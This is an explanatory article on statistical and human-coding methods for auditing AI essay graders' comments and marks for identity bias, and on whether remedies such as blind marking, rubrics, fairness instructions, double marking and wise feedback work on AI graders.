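Auditors can compare scores by subtracting them, but they can't do this with comments. They also have no equivalent of the human benchmark score, because an essay has no single right comment. Two comments can also differ in every word without being biased. For example, an LLM given the same prompt twice might write "Back up this claim" once and "Your point needs evidence" the other time, which is the same advice.

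Auditors can test comments for bias as they test scores, using pairs of submissions that differ only in the identity cue. They also need a way to measure how the comments in each pair differ. They can count words, measure how far apart the comments are in meaning, or have people code the comments without knowing the cue.

### Counting words

The simplest check is whether some words appear more often under one label than another, but raw comparisons mislead. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compared how Democratic and Republican senators talked about abortion. Subtracting one party's rate from the other's ranked "to" and "the" as the most partisan words, because common words have large random differences. Ratios instead favoured rare words. Republicans' odds of saying "April" were 7.4 times the Democrats', a bigger ratio than for words like "baby" (5.4).

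Their solution is the log-odds ratio with a prior. The prior is a set of expected counts, which the auditor adds to the real ones so that a handful of uses can't produce a huge ratio. For one word, the formula is:

*δ = ln[(fA + a) ÷ (nA + a₀ − fA − a)] − ln[(fB + a) ÷ (nB + a₀ − fB − a)]*

Here *fA* and *fB* are the number of times the word appears under labels A and B, and *nA* and *nB* are the total numbers of words. The prior adds *a* uses of the word and *a₀* words in all. A positive δ means that the word is more typical of label A. The auditor then divides δ by its approximate standard error to get a z-score:

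*z = δ ÷ √[1 ÷ (fA + a) + 1 ÷ (fB + a)]*

A z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction occurs by chance about 5% of the time. Suppose an AI grader comments on the same essays under both labels and writes 20,000 words for each label. The counts below are invented, and the prior is the combined comments scaled down to 1,000 words.

| Word | Uses under A | Uses under B | Prior uses | δ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
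| evidence | 120 | 80 | 5 | 0.39 | 2.76 |
| resilient | 1 | 4 | 0.125 | −1.30 | −1.22 |

The odds of "evidence" are 125 ÷ 20,875 under A and 85 ÷ 20,915 under B, and the log of their ratio is 0.39. The standard error is √(1/125 + 1/85), or 0.14, which gives a z-score of 2.76. "Resilient" has a much larger ratio, but five uses are too few to rule out chance.

The size of the prior affects which words make the list. If the auditor used all 40,000 words as the prior instead of scaling them down, the z-score for "evidence" would fall to 1.64, and the word would drop off. Monroe and colleagues also point out that a prior built from the texts under comparison uses the same data twice. Building it from comments on other essays would avoid this. The auditor should report the prior's size and source.

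Testing 2,000 words at the 1.96 threshold could produce up to about 100 false alarms. Tan and colleagues reduced this risk in the Stanford study by dropping words with fewer than 30 uses and keeping only those significant for more than one LLM. The z-score is also calculated as if each word were an independent draw, but a comment that uses the word "evidence" once is likely to use it again. To check a result, the auditor can randomly swap the two labels within each essay many times and see how often the swapped data produce a z-score at least as large as the original.

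Word counts are easy to run and can reveal changes that nobody thought to look for, such as the use of "systemic" in comments to students described as Black. But they ignore context, so "strong" counts the same in "a strong claim" and "not strong enough". They also compare rates, so they miss differences in length. If the comments under label B used the same mix of words but were half as long, no word would stand out, even though those students would get half as much advice.

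### Choosing and measuring on separate essays

An auditor can express the size of a shift in one number by measuring what share of the words in the comments are among the 20 most typical of a label, as Tan and colleagues did. This number is easy to understand, but it overstates the effect if the auditor picks the 20 words from the same comments used to measure their share.

Suppose a label has no effect on the comments, which use 1,000 different words, each about 50 times under each label. The 20 words that lean most towards label A by chance will appear about 62 times each under A and 38 times under B. Together they will make up about 2.5% of the words under A and 1.5% under B, which looks like a large bias. In new comments, the same 20 words would make up about 2% under both labels.

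*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) recommends splitting the data, so that researchers discover the measure on one part and estimate the effect on the other. The auditor can then swap the parts and average the two results, as *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) does, so that every essay contributes to the estimate. All the comments on one essay should go in the same part. Otherwise, comments on that essay could influence both the choice of measure and the estimated effect.

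Tan and colleagues report no such split. They checked that the word lists stabilized as they added essays, but that doesn't replace measuring on new essays. Their test with names applied the lists to new comments and found smaller effects, but names are also weaker cues than the descriptions they replaced, so we can't tell from the drop how much the original figures were inflated. The inflation shrinks as the sample grows, and each description had 2,400 sets of comments. Selection therefore can't plausibly explain why the share of words from the "Black" list nearly tripled, but it could account for more of the 0.6-point rise for girls.

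An auditor can avoid the problem altogether by choosing the word lists in advance. Du and colleagues, for example, used an existing list of academic words and existing ratings of how concrete words are.

### Measuring distance in meaning

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The model Du and colleagues used produces 3,072 numbers per comment. The usual measure of difference is cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens.

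A distance means little without a comparison, because two comments on the same essay will differ anyway. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare replies to a changed prompt with the normal variation among replies to the original one. Adapted to comments, a simple version of their test works like this:

1. Have the grader comment on each essay five times under label A and five times under label B.
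2. Convert all ten comments into vectors.
3. Calculate the average distance between comments with different labels, subtract the average distance between comments with the same label, and average this gap over all the essays.
4. Shuffle the labels among the ten comments on each essay and recalculate the gap. Repeat this 5,000 times.
5. Count the shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by 5,001. The result is the p-value.

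If 49 of 5,000 shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (49 + 1) ÷ (5,000 + 1), or about 0.01. Shuffling reuses the comments the auditor already has, so it takes almost no extra work.

The auditor should shuffle labels only within each essay. *Don't Change My View* (2025), which audits chatbots for ideological bias, similarly shuffles replies only within the same task. Du and colleagues shuffled comments from all the essays together. They had only one comment per version of each essay, so shuffling within an essay could only swap the labels on a single pair, which leaves the distance between the two comments unchanged. Generating several comments for each version solves this.

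As a control, Du and colleagues also ran the original essays through each model a second time. The test gave p-values below 0.05 for three of the six models, even though the essays were unchanged. Chance alone would produce three or more false positives about once in 450 tries, so the pooled test seems to be too sensitive. The main result still holds because the false positives came from differences of 0.0002 or 0.0003, while changing male words to female ones shifted the distance by 0.0075 to 0.0107. Those shifts are still small compared with the average distance in the control, which was 0.15 to 0.21.

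With enough runs, almost any change to a prompt will produce a statistically significant difference. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician RA Fisher was great. The output was yes about 87% of the time, and about 95% of the time when "RA" was written "R.A.". They propose comparing a changed prompt with a set of harmless variations instead of only the original. An auditor of comments could add sentences such as "The student sits near the window" or "The class meets on Tuesdays". An identity label is a concern if it changes the comments more than any of these sentences do.

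A distance test shows that comments changed, but not which students got the worse ones or whether the judgement of the essay changed. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) measured how similar LLMs' explanations for their scores were to a human rater's, using 30 essays by US students learning Chinese. The explanations were generally more similar when the scores differed by a point than when they matched. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average similarity was 0.62 when the scores were a point apart and 0.57 when they matched.

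A null result also does not prove that the comments are equivalent. Rauba and colleagues note that their test detects only differences that show up in the similarity measure. An embedding model might place "this claim has evidence" close to "this claim needs evidence", although a student would act on them very differently.

### Coding comments without knowing the label

Someone has to read the comments to find out whether they are better or worse. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) offer a model for doing this in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, which compares comments by OpenAI's o1 and nine teaching assistants on students' explanations of computer code. Three raters scored 360 comments from 0 to 2 on five criteria, without knowing whether a person or the LLM had written them. They first scored three practice batches of 20, discussed their disagreements and refined the rubric.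 They had considered a four-point scale but couldn't apply it reliably.

Their rubric needs changes for a bias audit. It gives 0 for praise both when a comment ignores what the student did well and when it praises something the student did badly. These are opposite faults, and positive feedback bias would produce the second. Coders should therefore split each comment into separate remarks and record what each one does:

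| Feature | What the coders record |
|---|---|
| Praise | Number of specific, vague and undeserved compliments |
| Criticism | Number of correct criticisms, and how many say what to do about the problem |
| Depth | Whether each criticism concerns argument, evidence and structure, or spelling and grammar |
| Tone | Whether each remark offers a choice or gives an order, and whether it implies low ability |

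The coders need to see the essay, because they can't otherwise tell whether praise is deserved. They must not see the label in the prompt, but some comments reveal it with phrases like "young Black leaders" or "girls like us". Someone else should count these phrases as a separate result, then mask them before coding starts. The auditor can also ask coders to guess the label for each comment. If they guess better than chance, the coding wasn't fully blind.

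Two or more people should code the same comments independently so that the auditor can measure agreement. Tan and colleagues coded their lists of distinctive words by discussing each word until they agreed, so we don't know how often they would have disagreed if they had coded independently. They also don't describe the coding as blind.

Researchers usually report agreement between raters as kappa, which can be low even when raters usually agree, if nearly every comment gets the same code. Chen and colleagues' raters gave identical scores for conversational tone more than 90% of the time, but two of the three pairs of raters had kappas of only about 0.25. Two coders who each gave 95% of comments the top score would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so actual agreement of 93% would give a kappa of only 0.26. Auditors should report both kappa and the percentage of identical scores.

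Coding takes time, but a few hundred comments can be enough for an audit. Suppose the difference in the number of useful criticisms between paired comments has an SD of 1.5, and the auditor wants to detect an average loss of 0.3 criticisms per essay. The formula for paired scores gives 196 essays, or 392 comments. The essays should be a random sample. Du and colleagues read the pairs that differed most to interpret their distances, which is useful for finding examples but doesn't reliably show what a typical student receives.

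Blind coding can show which group gets less criticism, emptier praise or a more controlling tone. But it depends on the coders' idea of a good comment and can't show how a comment affects the student who reads it.

### Which outcomes matter?

The share of criticisms that concern argument is an obvious outcome to compare, because comments to supposed English learners shifted away from argument in the Stanford study. By itself, however, a share can mislead, as these invented comments on one essay show:

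| Prompt | Criticisms of argument | Criticisms of language | Share on argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Label A | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Label B | 2 | 2 | 50% |

Under label A, the student gets all the advice on argument plus extra help with language, while under label B the student gets only half the advice on argument and no extra help with language. Advice on argument makes up the same share of the feedback in both cases, so the auditor has to report counts as well as shares.

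The number of actionable criticisms is a closer measure of what the student needs. A criticism is actionable if it identifies a real problem and gives the student a way to fix it. The definition has to include accuracy because LLMs sometimes invent faults, and counting those would reward a grader for criticising more. Chen and colleagues cite a study that found made-up content in 23.5% of GPT-4's feedback on student project reports.

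Auditors can also create a rough benchmark for comments by having two teachers list the main faults in each essay before seeing any AI output. Coders then count how many of those faults each comment mentions. A grader that consistently mentions fewer of them under one label than under another is withholding criticism, regardless of how the comments are worded.

The strongest test is whether students' revisions improve. Chen and colleagues describe a 2024 trial by Meyer and others, in which 459 tenth-graders learning English wrote and revised an essay. Students who received comments from GPT-3.5 Turbo improved by 0.19 standard deviations more than those told only to revise. This average may hide differences between groups, since some may gain a lot and others nothing.

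A bias trial could randomly assign students to get comments from the same tool either with or without access to their school records. Every student would get comments the school might have used anyway, and none would get comments written for an invented identity. If English learners revised better without the records, the English learner label would be harming them. If they revised better with the records, the extra attention to language would be good teaching, even if counting words in the comments made it look like stereotyping.

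Such a trial would have to be large. Detecting an average benefit of 0.19 SD takes about 870 students, half of them with comments and half without. Detecting whether one group benefits half as much as another takes about 13,900, if the groups are the same size. Adjusting for the quality of the first draft would reduce both numbers. Raters who don't know the student's group should score the revisions, because an automated scorer could add its own bias.

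Better revisions don't always mean students have learned more. In Meyer's trial, the gain on a new essay was 0.13 SD and not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues cite a programming trial in which nearly all the benefits of LLM feedback disappeared once students stopped receiving it. A new task some weeks later would measure lasting harm better than revisions do.

### Can an LLM judge the comments?

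An LLM could code thousands of comments cheaply. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) shows how to set this up. It tested whether AI systems that respond to speech treat speakers differently by accent and gender. Gemini 3 Flash was given each question and reply, but not who had spoken, and rated 2,880 replies for helpfulness, assumed competence, formality and condescension.

Hiding the label from LLM judges is essential because information about authors affects their verdicts. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), adding cues such as an author's age or education shifted verdicts by an average of 18% on one set of texts and 23% on another. The cues appeared in only 10% and 2% of the judges' explanations, so reading those explanations is a poor way to check for bias. Gender cues had no systematic effect.

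Even without the label, the judge may be inaccurate on the most important criterion, whether a comment identifies the student's errors. Chen and colleagues had o1 score the same 360 comments as their human raters. On this criterion, the raters' kappas with each other were 0.44 to 0.46, but their kappas with o1 were only 0.14 to 0.28. This was where o1 agreed least with people, and an auditor would need it to detect withheld criticism. The model also rated its own comments higher, and the teaching assistants' comments lower, than the human raters did.

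A judge model's preference for its own writing might not matter in a paired audit, where the same model writes both comments. A bigger risk is that the judge and the grader share a preference. If people's ratings trained the grader to be gentle with some students, similar ratings may have trained the judge to prefer gentle comments. The judge would then score warm, empty praise highly regardless of the student's label, and the students who got the most of it would appear to have the best feedback. A judge from another company helps only if its training was different in this respect.

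Length may also bias the judge if one group's comments are longer. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 types of bias and found that even strong models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several. The student's essay can also influence the judge if the auditor includes it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which models spoke positively of African Americans when race was explicit but judged people negatively when only their dialect implied their race. The essay's influence should largely cancel out in a paired test, where the essay is the same under both labels, but not when the auditor compares comments on different students' essays.

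An AI judge is safer when it does a narrow task, such as quoting every criticism in a comment and labeling each one as about the argument or the language. People can check those quotations against the comment more easily than they can check a rating of 8 out of 10. The auditor can also test the judge by deleting a criticism from some comments and seeing whether its count goes down.

Auditors need to check the judge's accuracy separately under each label. If each comment contains five criticisms, but those under label B are more tactful, the judge might miss 40% of them, compared with 20% under label A. It would then count four criticisms per comment under A and three under B, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that criticism was withheld under B. Blind human coding of a few hundred comments from each label would reveal the difference, and the auditor could then correct the judge's counts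 or stop using the judge.

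## Do the remedies used for human markers work on AI?

When an audit finds bias in an AI grader, a school can try the remedies it already uses on teachers. Hiding names and labels works at least as well on software as on people. Rubrics and instructions to be fair carry over less reliably, and marking an essay twice with the same model does not reduce the model's bias. Schools can also use remedies on software that they could not use on a teacher, such as correcting every mark by a formula afterwards.

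### Blind marking

Blind marking works on people because markers can't favour or penalise a student without knowing who the student is. It works less well when teachers mark their own classes, because they may recognise the handwriting or remember a draft. An AI grader has no memory of the student's earlier work if each essay goes into a fresh conversation. Code can also delete the name, filename and school record from every submission, so the grader isn't told who the student is unless the school's platform passes the records along some other way.

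Blind marking can remove much more bias from an AI tool's comments than from its marks. Names barely changed average marks in the test on current models, so there is little bias of that kind to remove from scores. The Stanford study varied only the description of the student, so deleting that description would have removed every shift in the comments that the researchers measured.

Deleting a student's name leaves other clues in the essay, such as a mention of a quinceañera. Developers can delete those too, but even thorough deletion leaves traces. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) had language models neutralise names, pronouns, titles, family words such as "daughter" and gendered job titles in 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They then trained another model to predict each applicant's gender from the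 remaining text. Given one woman's application and one man's, it could tell which was which 81% of the time, compared with 99.6% before the edits and 50% for guessing. The figure for school essays is probably lower, because one essay contains far less about a person than an application file does.

A model that learns from biased human marks has a reason to use these traces, because identity helps it predict the marks. To measure this, Isley and colleagues raised men's admissions scores and lowered women's by random amounts, then trained models on the altered scores. In simplified form, their result is:

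*bias in the trained model = bias it would have had anyway + gap added to the scores × how strongly the text reveals gender*

For the full applications, the last factor was 0.91, where 1 would mean that the text reveals gender perfectly. If the altered scores favour men by two points in total, the model passes on about 1.8 of them. By the same reasoning, a grader trained on marks that penalise English learners will reproduce most of the penalty if those students' essays are easy to recognise, even if it is never given their names.

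Rewriting essays into standard English before marking would remove more cues about the student. If the rubric covers only the causes of a war, the student's dialect shouldn't affect the mark, and rewriting would hide it from the grader. Rewriting doesn't work for any rubric with marks for grammar, vocabulary or style, because it removes the evidence for those marks.

Rewriting can destroy evidence in history too. In African American English, "he be working" means that he works regularly, so a model that changes it to "he is working" has changed the claim. When a sentence is unclear, the rewriting model has to guess what the student meant, and may connect two ideas that the student didn't connect. The mark then depends partly on the rewriting model. Comments would refer to sentences the student didn't write, and students who found out could reasonably conclude that their own English has to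 be replaced before anyone will judge their ideas.

Rewriting would be safer as a check. The school marks both the original and the rewritten essay, and a teacher reads both if the marks differ by more than the normal variation between runs. The gap may mean that the grader penalises dialect or that the rewriting improved the argument, and the teacher can usually tell which.

### Rubrics

A rubric replaces a general impression with specific questions, which leaves less room for a marker's expectations about the student. The best-known test of this on teachers is David Quinn's experiment, which found the 4.7-point gap between a "White" and a "Black" child's writing. He describes it in Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*.

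In a web survey, 1,549 US teachers read a short account of a weekend in a child's handwriting, supposedly by a second-grade boy (about seven years old). Half the teachers saw a version that called the boy's brother Dashawn, and the other half saw an otherwise identical version that called him Connor. Teachers first rated the writing on a seven-step scale from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", with no explanation of what grade level meant. On the next screen, from which they could not go back, they rated it again with a four-step rubric that asked only how well the boy had recounted an event.

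On the vague scale, 35% of teachers rated the "Connor" version at grade level or above, compared with about 30% for the "Dashawn" version. On the rubric, about 37% gave each version one of the top two ratings. The gap on the vague scale was about 8 points among White teachers and 7 points among women. There was no evidence of bias among teachers of colour, and the gap among men was small and not statistically significant.

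The result is less certain than one might expect with so many teachers. By a rough calculation, a 4.7-point gap in a sample of this size is only just statistically significant, and the margin of error around the rubric's zero gap is nearly 5 points either way. Teachers always used the rubric second, so they may have been reading more carefully by then. The rubric also had fewer levels and covered a narrower skill. Quinn acknowledges that the number of levels may have mattered, and that a rubric may have less effect when teachers know the student.

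Asking an LLM for a mark out of 10 gives it about as little guidance as Quinn's vague scale gave teachers, so a rubric might help for the same reason. In *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, the nearest equivalent to his experiment, describing the writer raised scores, and adding a rubric lowered them by about as much. But the rubric also lowered scores when the writer was not described, which suggests that it made the marking harsher without making it less sensitive to the description.

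*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested whether a full rubric brings AI marks closer to human ones. Five open-weight models received either a short prompt with only the names of the criteria and the scale, or the full rubric text. When the models gave each US school essay one overall mark, the full rubric helped all five. Llama 3.1 70B's agreement with human raters, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, rose from 0.533 to 0.601, and its average mark went from 0.39 points below the human average to 0.05 below.

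The full rubric usually lowered agreement with human markers when the models had to give several separate marks. When Llama 3.1 70B marked English learners' essays on six criteria, its agreement fell from 0.321 to 0.235. The models were also consistently harsher than people on grammar and conventions. A long, detailed rubric therefore isn't a safe default. Corsi and colleagues likewise found that two of their three models matched human markers best without one.

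Separate marks for argument and grammar look like a protection for English learners, because a weak grammar mark shouldn't lower the mark for ideas. This works only if the model can judge the two separately. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) tested this inside 25 small open-weight models, using answers from an English exam for university students in Taiwan. The test had three steps:

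1. The researchers took 26 strong answers and had another LLM spoil one criterion at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary. Two trained raters checked all 104 spoiled versions.
2. They recorded the numbers that each scoring model computes internally while it reads an answer. The average difference between the good and spoiled versions gave a "direction" for each criterion.
3. They added one of these directions to the model's internal numbers while it marked a spoiled answer, and measured how far the mark rose.

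If the model handled the criteria separately, adding the grammar direction should raise the mark for an answer with spoiled grammar much more than adding the vocabulary direction would. On average, the matching direction raised marks by only 0.007 points more than a non-matching one, about 2% of the effect. The spelling and punctuation direction had the strongest general influence on marks, while the direction for relevance of argument had no detectable effect.

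In these models, then, scores on different criteria tend to move together. An English learner's missing articles could lower her mark for argument even if the rubric lists grammar and argument separately. Human raters have a similar weakness, the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences every mark. The models may have learned it from people.

These results may not apply to the chatbots that teachers use. All 25 models were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, and the largest had about 10 billion parameters. Their marks agreed only modestly with human marks (median correlation 0.41), though the seven models that agreed most closely showed the same pattern.

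A rubric can work better when the LLM scores only the individual criteria and a formula makes the overall judgement. Isley and colleagues worked with admissions staff to write 396 specific measures of an application, covering areas such as coursework, grades and work experience. GPT-5-series models scored each application on every measure, and a simple statistical formula, trained on the altered admissions scores, combined the results. When the alteration favoured men most, by an average of five points on a scale from 4 to 20, a model trained on the full text put almost no women in its top 20%. The rubric-based formula selected a more balanced and better-qualified group, and swapping the applicant's apparent gender hardly changed its scores.

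This method blocks bias only on features that the rubric leaves out. When the researchers simulated scores that over-rewarded economics, business and engineering degrees, the formula reproduced this bias because the rubric included degree subject. A marking rubric with an item for formal vocabulary could likewise pass on raters' tendency to over-reward it.

Some tests already limit how much an LLM can influence the final score. According to Huang and colleagues, each rating that an LLM contributes to the Duolingo English Test can affect the final score only through one sub-skill. The system that Walsh and Ivan tested checks for specific content and leaves the final mark to a formula.

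### Instructions to be fair

Bias training is based on the idea that teachers who notice their stereotypes will correct for them. Quinn writes that research doesn't show current forms of training to be especially promising for changing behaviour, and there is a possible reason in his own data. After the marking, 675 of the teachers took a test of how quickly they connected Black and White faces with words such as "intelligent" and "unskilled". On average they connected White faces with competence more readily, but those who did so most strongly were not detectably more biased in their marking.

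If attitudes don't predict marks, a course that improves attitudes may not change the marks. The evidence for this is limited, because fewer than half of the teachers produced a usable result and the test is a doubtful measure of any one person's attitudes.

An anti-bias instruction in a prompt accompanies every essay, so its effect can't fade before marking begins, as the effect of a training course can. But there is little evidence that it has an effect. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, both models penalised informal essays although the prompt told them not to. The study didn't run the same essays without that instruction, so the instruction may have reduced the penalty or done nothing.

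A school can test the instruction by having the AI mark a standard and an informal version of each essay, with and without the instruction. If the informal version scores 1.2 points lower without the instruction and 0.9 points lower with it, the instruction has removed a quarter of the penalty.

The wording of the instruction probably matters. "Do not take marks off for missing articles" names a specific deduction, but "Be fair to all students" does not specify what fairness requires, so the model might add marks whenever the prompt mentions a minority group.

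Removing the cause of a bias is more dependable than telling the model to disregard it. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* describes a plan to test instructions to ignore earlier marks in a conversation. For now it recommends grading each submission in a separate session, so the model has no earlier marks to ignore. Deleting a label, instead of asking the model to overlook it, likewise removes the source of the bias.

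### Double marking

Double marking helps because two people make partly different mistakes. For example, only one of them may be tired or dislike slang. Averaging two independent marks halves the variance of their random errors, and a large disagreement shows that a script needs another look. But double marking can't remove a bias that both markers share, and their agreement will hide it.

Running one model twice is like having the same teacher mark an essay again on another day. Suppose a fair mark is 4, but the model takes off a mark for missing articles and its scores also vary randomly. Five runs might give 3, 3, 2, 4 and 3, for an average of 3. More runs would reduce the effect of the random variation, but the average would stay near 3 instead of rising to 4.

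A different model makes a better second marker if it doesn't share the first model's habits, but LLMs have many habits in common. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which LLMs agreed with one another more than human raters agreed with each other or with the LLMs. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so three models giving an essay a 3 is weaker evidence for that score than three teachers doing so.

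Baumartz and colleagues tested 15 open-weight LLMs on 631 German-language answers from economics and medical education assessments, using 103 marking criteria. When the best-performing combination of model and prompt replaced one of the human raters, agreement among the raters stayed the same or improved on 91 of the criteria. This is good evidence that an LLM can serve as one marker alongside people, but not that it marks fairly, because a model can agree with the raters by copying their bias. The researchers tried 523 prompt configurations, so a school that copies this approach should check the winning combination on new answers.

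Averaging a panel's marks also averages its biases. Suppose three models shift English learners' marks by −0.5, −0.4 and 0 points. The panel's average shifts them by −0.3, so the school would do better to use the third model alone. A panel helps most when its members err in opposite directions. Baumartz and colleagues cite research by Weidmann and others in which simply combining models wasn't enough, but pairing two with opposite biases improved the results.

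To choose such a pair, someone has to measure each model's bias for the groups and type of task in question, and do so again after every update. It is easier to send a teacher the essays on which the panel's models disagree, but this won't catch biases that all the models share.

### Wise feedback

Wise feedback, which pairs criticism with high standards and reassurance, addresses students' uncertainty about a marker's motives. Students who know that others hold stereotypes about their group can't easily tell whether harsh comments reflect their work or the marker's prejudice.

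In *The mentor's dilemma*, Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) gave Black and White undergraduates detailed, mostly negative comments from a White reviewer on essays they had written. When the criticism came alone, Black students were more likely than White students to think the reviewer was biased, and were the least motivated. Adding general praise only partly reduced the difference in suspicion. When the reviewer instead mentioned high standards and assured students they could meet them, the difference disappeared. In a second experiment, mentioning high standards without the assurance removed the difference in suspicion, but Black students were still less motivated.

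These experiments measured students' self-reported motivation, whereas *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2013) measured students' behavior. In its first classroom experiment, 22 Black and 22 White seventh-graders wrote essays about a personal hero. White teachers wrote their usual comments, and the researchers attached a note in the teacher's handwriting. Half the students got a note explaining that the teacher had written the comments because "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach ...". The other half were told that the comments were there "so that you'll have feedback on your paper". Teachers didn't know which student got which note.

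Among Black students, 64% revised their essays after the wise note and 27% after the neutral one. Among White students, the figures were 82% and 64%. The researchers report a significant effect for Black students after adjusting for gender, teacher and the quality of the first draft. But only 11 Black students received each note, and 7 revised after the wise note compared with 3 after the neutral one. Without any adjustment, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five.

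The researchers repeated the experiment the next year with 44 new students, all of whom had to revise. Black students' revised essays averaged 11.5 out of 15 with the wise note and 9.3 with the neutral one. Coders who didn't know the students' race or which note they had received also scored the wise-note group higher. The gain for White students was smaller and not statistically significant. In both years, Black students who distrusted their school gained the most. The two experiments support each other, but the samples are too small to show that the note helps Black students more than White ones.

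A later test with older students, *Wise feedback and trust in higher education* (Troy, Moua and Van Boekel, 2024), randomly gave 94 undergraduates a wise or a neutral message and found that the two groups reported similar trust in their university and instructor. Trust was high from the start, so there was little mistrust to repair. With so few students, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of nearly 0.6 SD or more, so it doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

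All these experiments tested messages that students received, not whether teachers can learn to write them. *Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback* (Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues, 2025) describes a training course of about five hours that aims to teach this skill. The largest pilot had 36 teachers and measured their confidence and understanding, but not their students' work.

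The University of Southern California experiment tested a much shorter instruction on 963 US teachers. Copur-Gencturk, Thacker and Cimpian asked them to comment on identical maths work shown with photographs of different children. Half received only a request for specific feedback. The other half also had to emphasise their high standards and the student's potential to meet them. Pedro's *What happens when teachers are asked to communicate high expectations?* (2026) gives the results:

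| Content of the feedback | Usual request | High-expectations instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Both strengths and weaknesses | 26.4% | 38.6% |
| Positive remark about mathematical ability | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Negative remark about mathematical ability | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| Negative remark about effort | 0.5% | 2.8% |

The instruction was meant to help students who face stereotypes. It made comments more balanced, but it also prompted some stereotyping, with a few teachers judging the child without being asked. Negative remarks about ability increased for both Black and White girls, and negative remarks about effort increased significantly for every group except White boys. These remarks were rare, and the researchers didn't measure how children would react to them. Teachers didn't get better at analysing whether the solution was right, and their suggestions weren't more tailored to the student.

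None of these experiments tested whether the same instruction in a prompt would improve AI comments, and the nearest evidence concerns a different feature of comments. In *Developing Language Models for Power-Affirming Writing Feedback*, Tan, Mah and colleagues scored comments by how far they treated the student as an author, for example by building on the student's own words. Better prompting modestly raised the average score of LLMs' comments but not the score of the best ones. Fine-tuning Llama 2, a model from 2023, produced higher scores than prompting did. Current models follow instructions much better, so prompting may now achieve more.

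Even a perfectly worded assurance might not work, because its effect depends on who gives it. A student can believe a teacher who says "I know that you can reach them" because the teacher knows the student. Yeager and colleagues included only students with average grades of B or C, because they feared that the note would seem insincere to students with Ds and Fs and that A students would see little to improve. If a chatbot attaches the sentence to every essay regardless of who wrote it, most students would probably skip it by the tenth essay. Students may also have different suspicions about software than about teachers, such as that it doesn't care about them at all.

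One part of the classroom experiments' method suits software. The researchers attached a fixed note to comments someone else had written, and code could do the same without involving the model. A teacher could write the note and decide which essays it honestly fits, while the AI tool writes the criticism. This avoids the risk in the Southern California experiment, where each teacher interpreted the instruction differently.

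An encouraging note still needs to come with criticism. In the first classroom experiment, teachers marked an average of eight language errors per essay and added questions and suggestions about the ideas. If an AI tool gives Black students fewer useful criticisms, an encouraging note will leave them believing that they can reach a high standard, but it won't explain how.

### Remedies that only software allows

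A developer can retrain a model on better data in days, while retraining a person's judgement takes years and may fail. For a grader that learns from human marks, the obvious fix is for several raters to re-mark the training essays blind, using a rubric that specifies whether dialect counts. Baumartz and colleagues cite work by Amorim and others in which scoring models performed better after the researchers removed rater bias from the training data. Schools can't retrain a commercial chatbot this way, so they depend on its developer.

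Developers have also tried to remove information about identity from the numbers that a model uses to represent a text. Isley and colleagues tested a method that makes those numbers uncorrelated with gender. It pushes the model towards selecting men and women in proportion to their share of the pool, which penalises whichever group is stronger. As a group, the people it selected had lower true scores than those the rubric-based formula chose.

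Another method scores each application twice, once with male cues and once with female cues, and averages the two scores. The average can't depend on the cue, so the method always passes a counterfactual test. But the model for the applications had slightly favoured women even before the researchers altered any scores, apparently because gender was a proxy for qualifications that the model didn't capture. Averaging removed this advantage, and well-qualified women lost places. Passing a counterfactual test therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions. For an essay with a label in the prompt, deleting the label also passes the test and requires scoring the essay only once.

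Recalibration adjusts a model's marks without changing the model. Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating how far a model's marks differ from human ones on a small set of essays, then correcting all its marks by that amount. They found that very small sets were enough to detect harshness on grammar, while errors in marking content and organisation usually took many more essays to detect. Estimating an error well enough to correct it takes more essays than detecting it.

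Adding the same correction to every mark can't close a gap between groups. Suppose a grader marks native speakers 0.5 points too low and English learners 1.5 points too low, and the groups are equally large. Correcting the average error adds one point to every mark, so native speakers score 0.5 points too high and English learners 0.5 too low, which leaves a one-point gap. Separate corrections for each group would close the gap on average but fail a counterfactual test, because changing only a student's group label would change the mark. Correcting each criterion separately is better. If the grader is too harsh only on grammar, a correction to the grammar mark that grows with the number of errors would help English learners most without using their group label.

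A developer can enforce the same policy on comments for all students. The policy might require the tool to identify the two most serious weaknesses in each essay's argument and its most frequent language error, and code could reject any comment that leaves one out. A teacher with 150 essays would struggle to apply such a rule as strictly to the last as to the first. The rule sets how much criticism students get but not its quality or tone, so those still need an audit.

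A completely uniform policy would also rule out useful adaptation, such as fuller explanations of grammar for English learners. The school can keep such adaptation by generating the required criticisms without any student record, then using the record only to add explanations.

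## Do teachers catch biased AI marks, and who must check?

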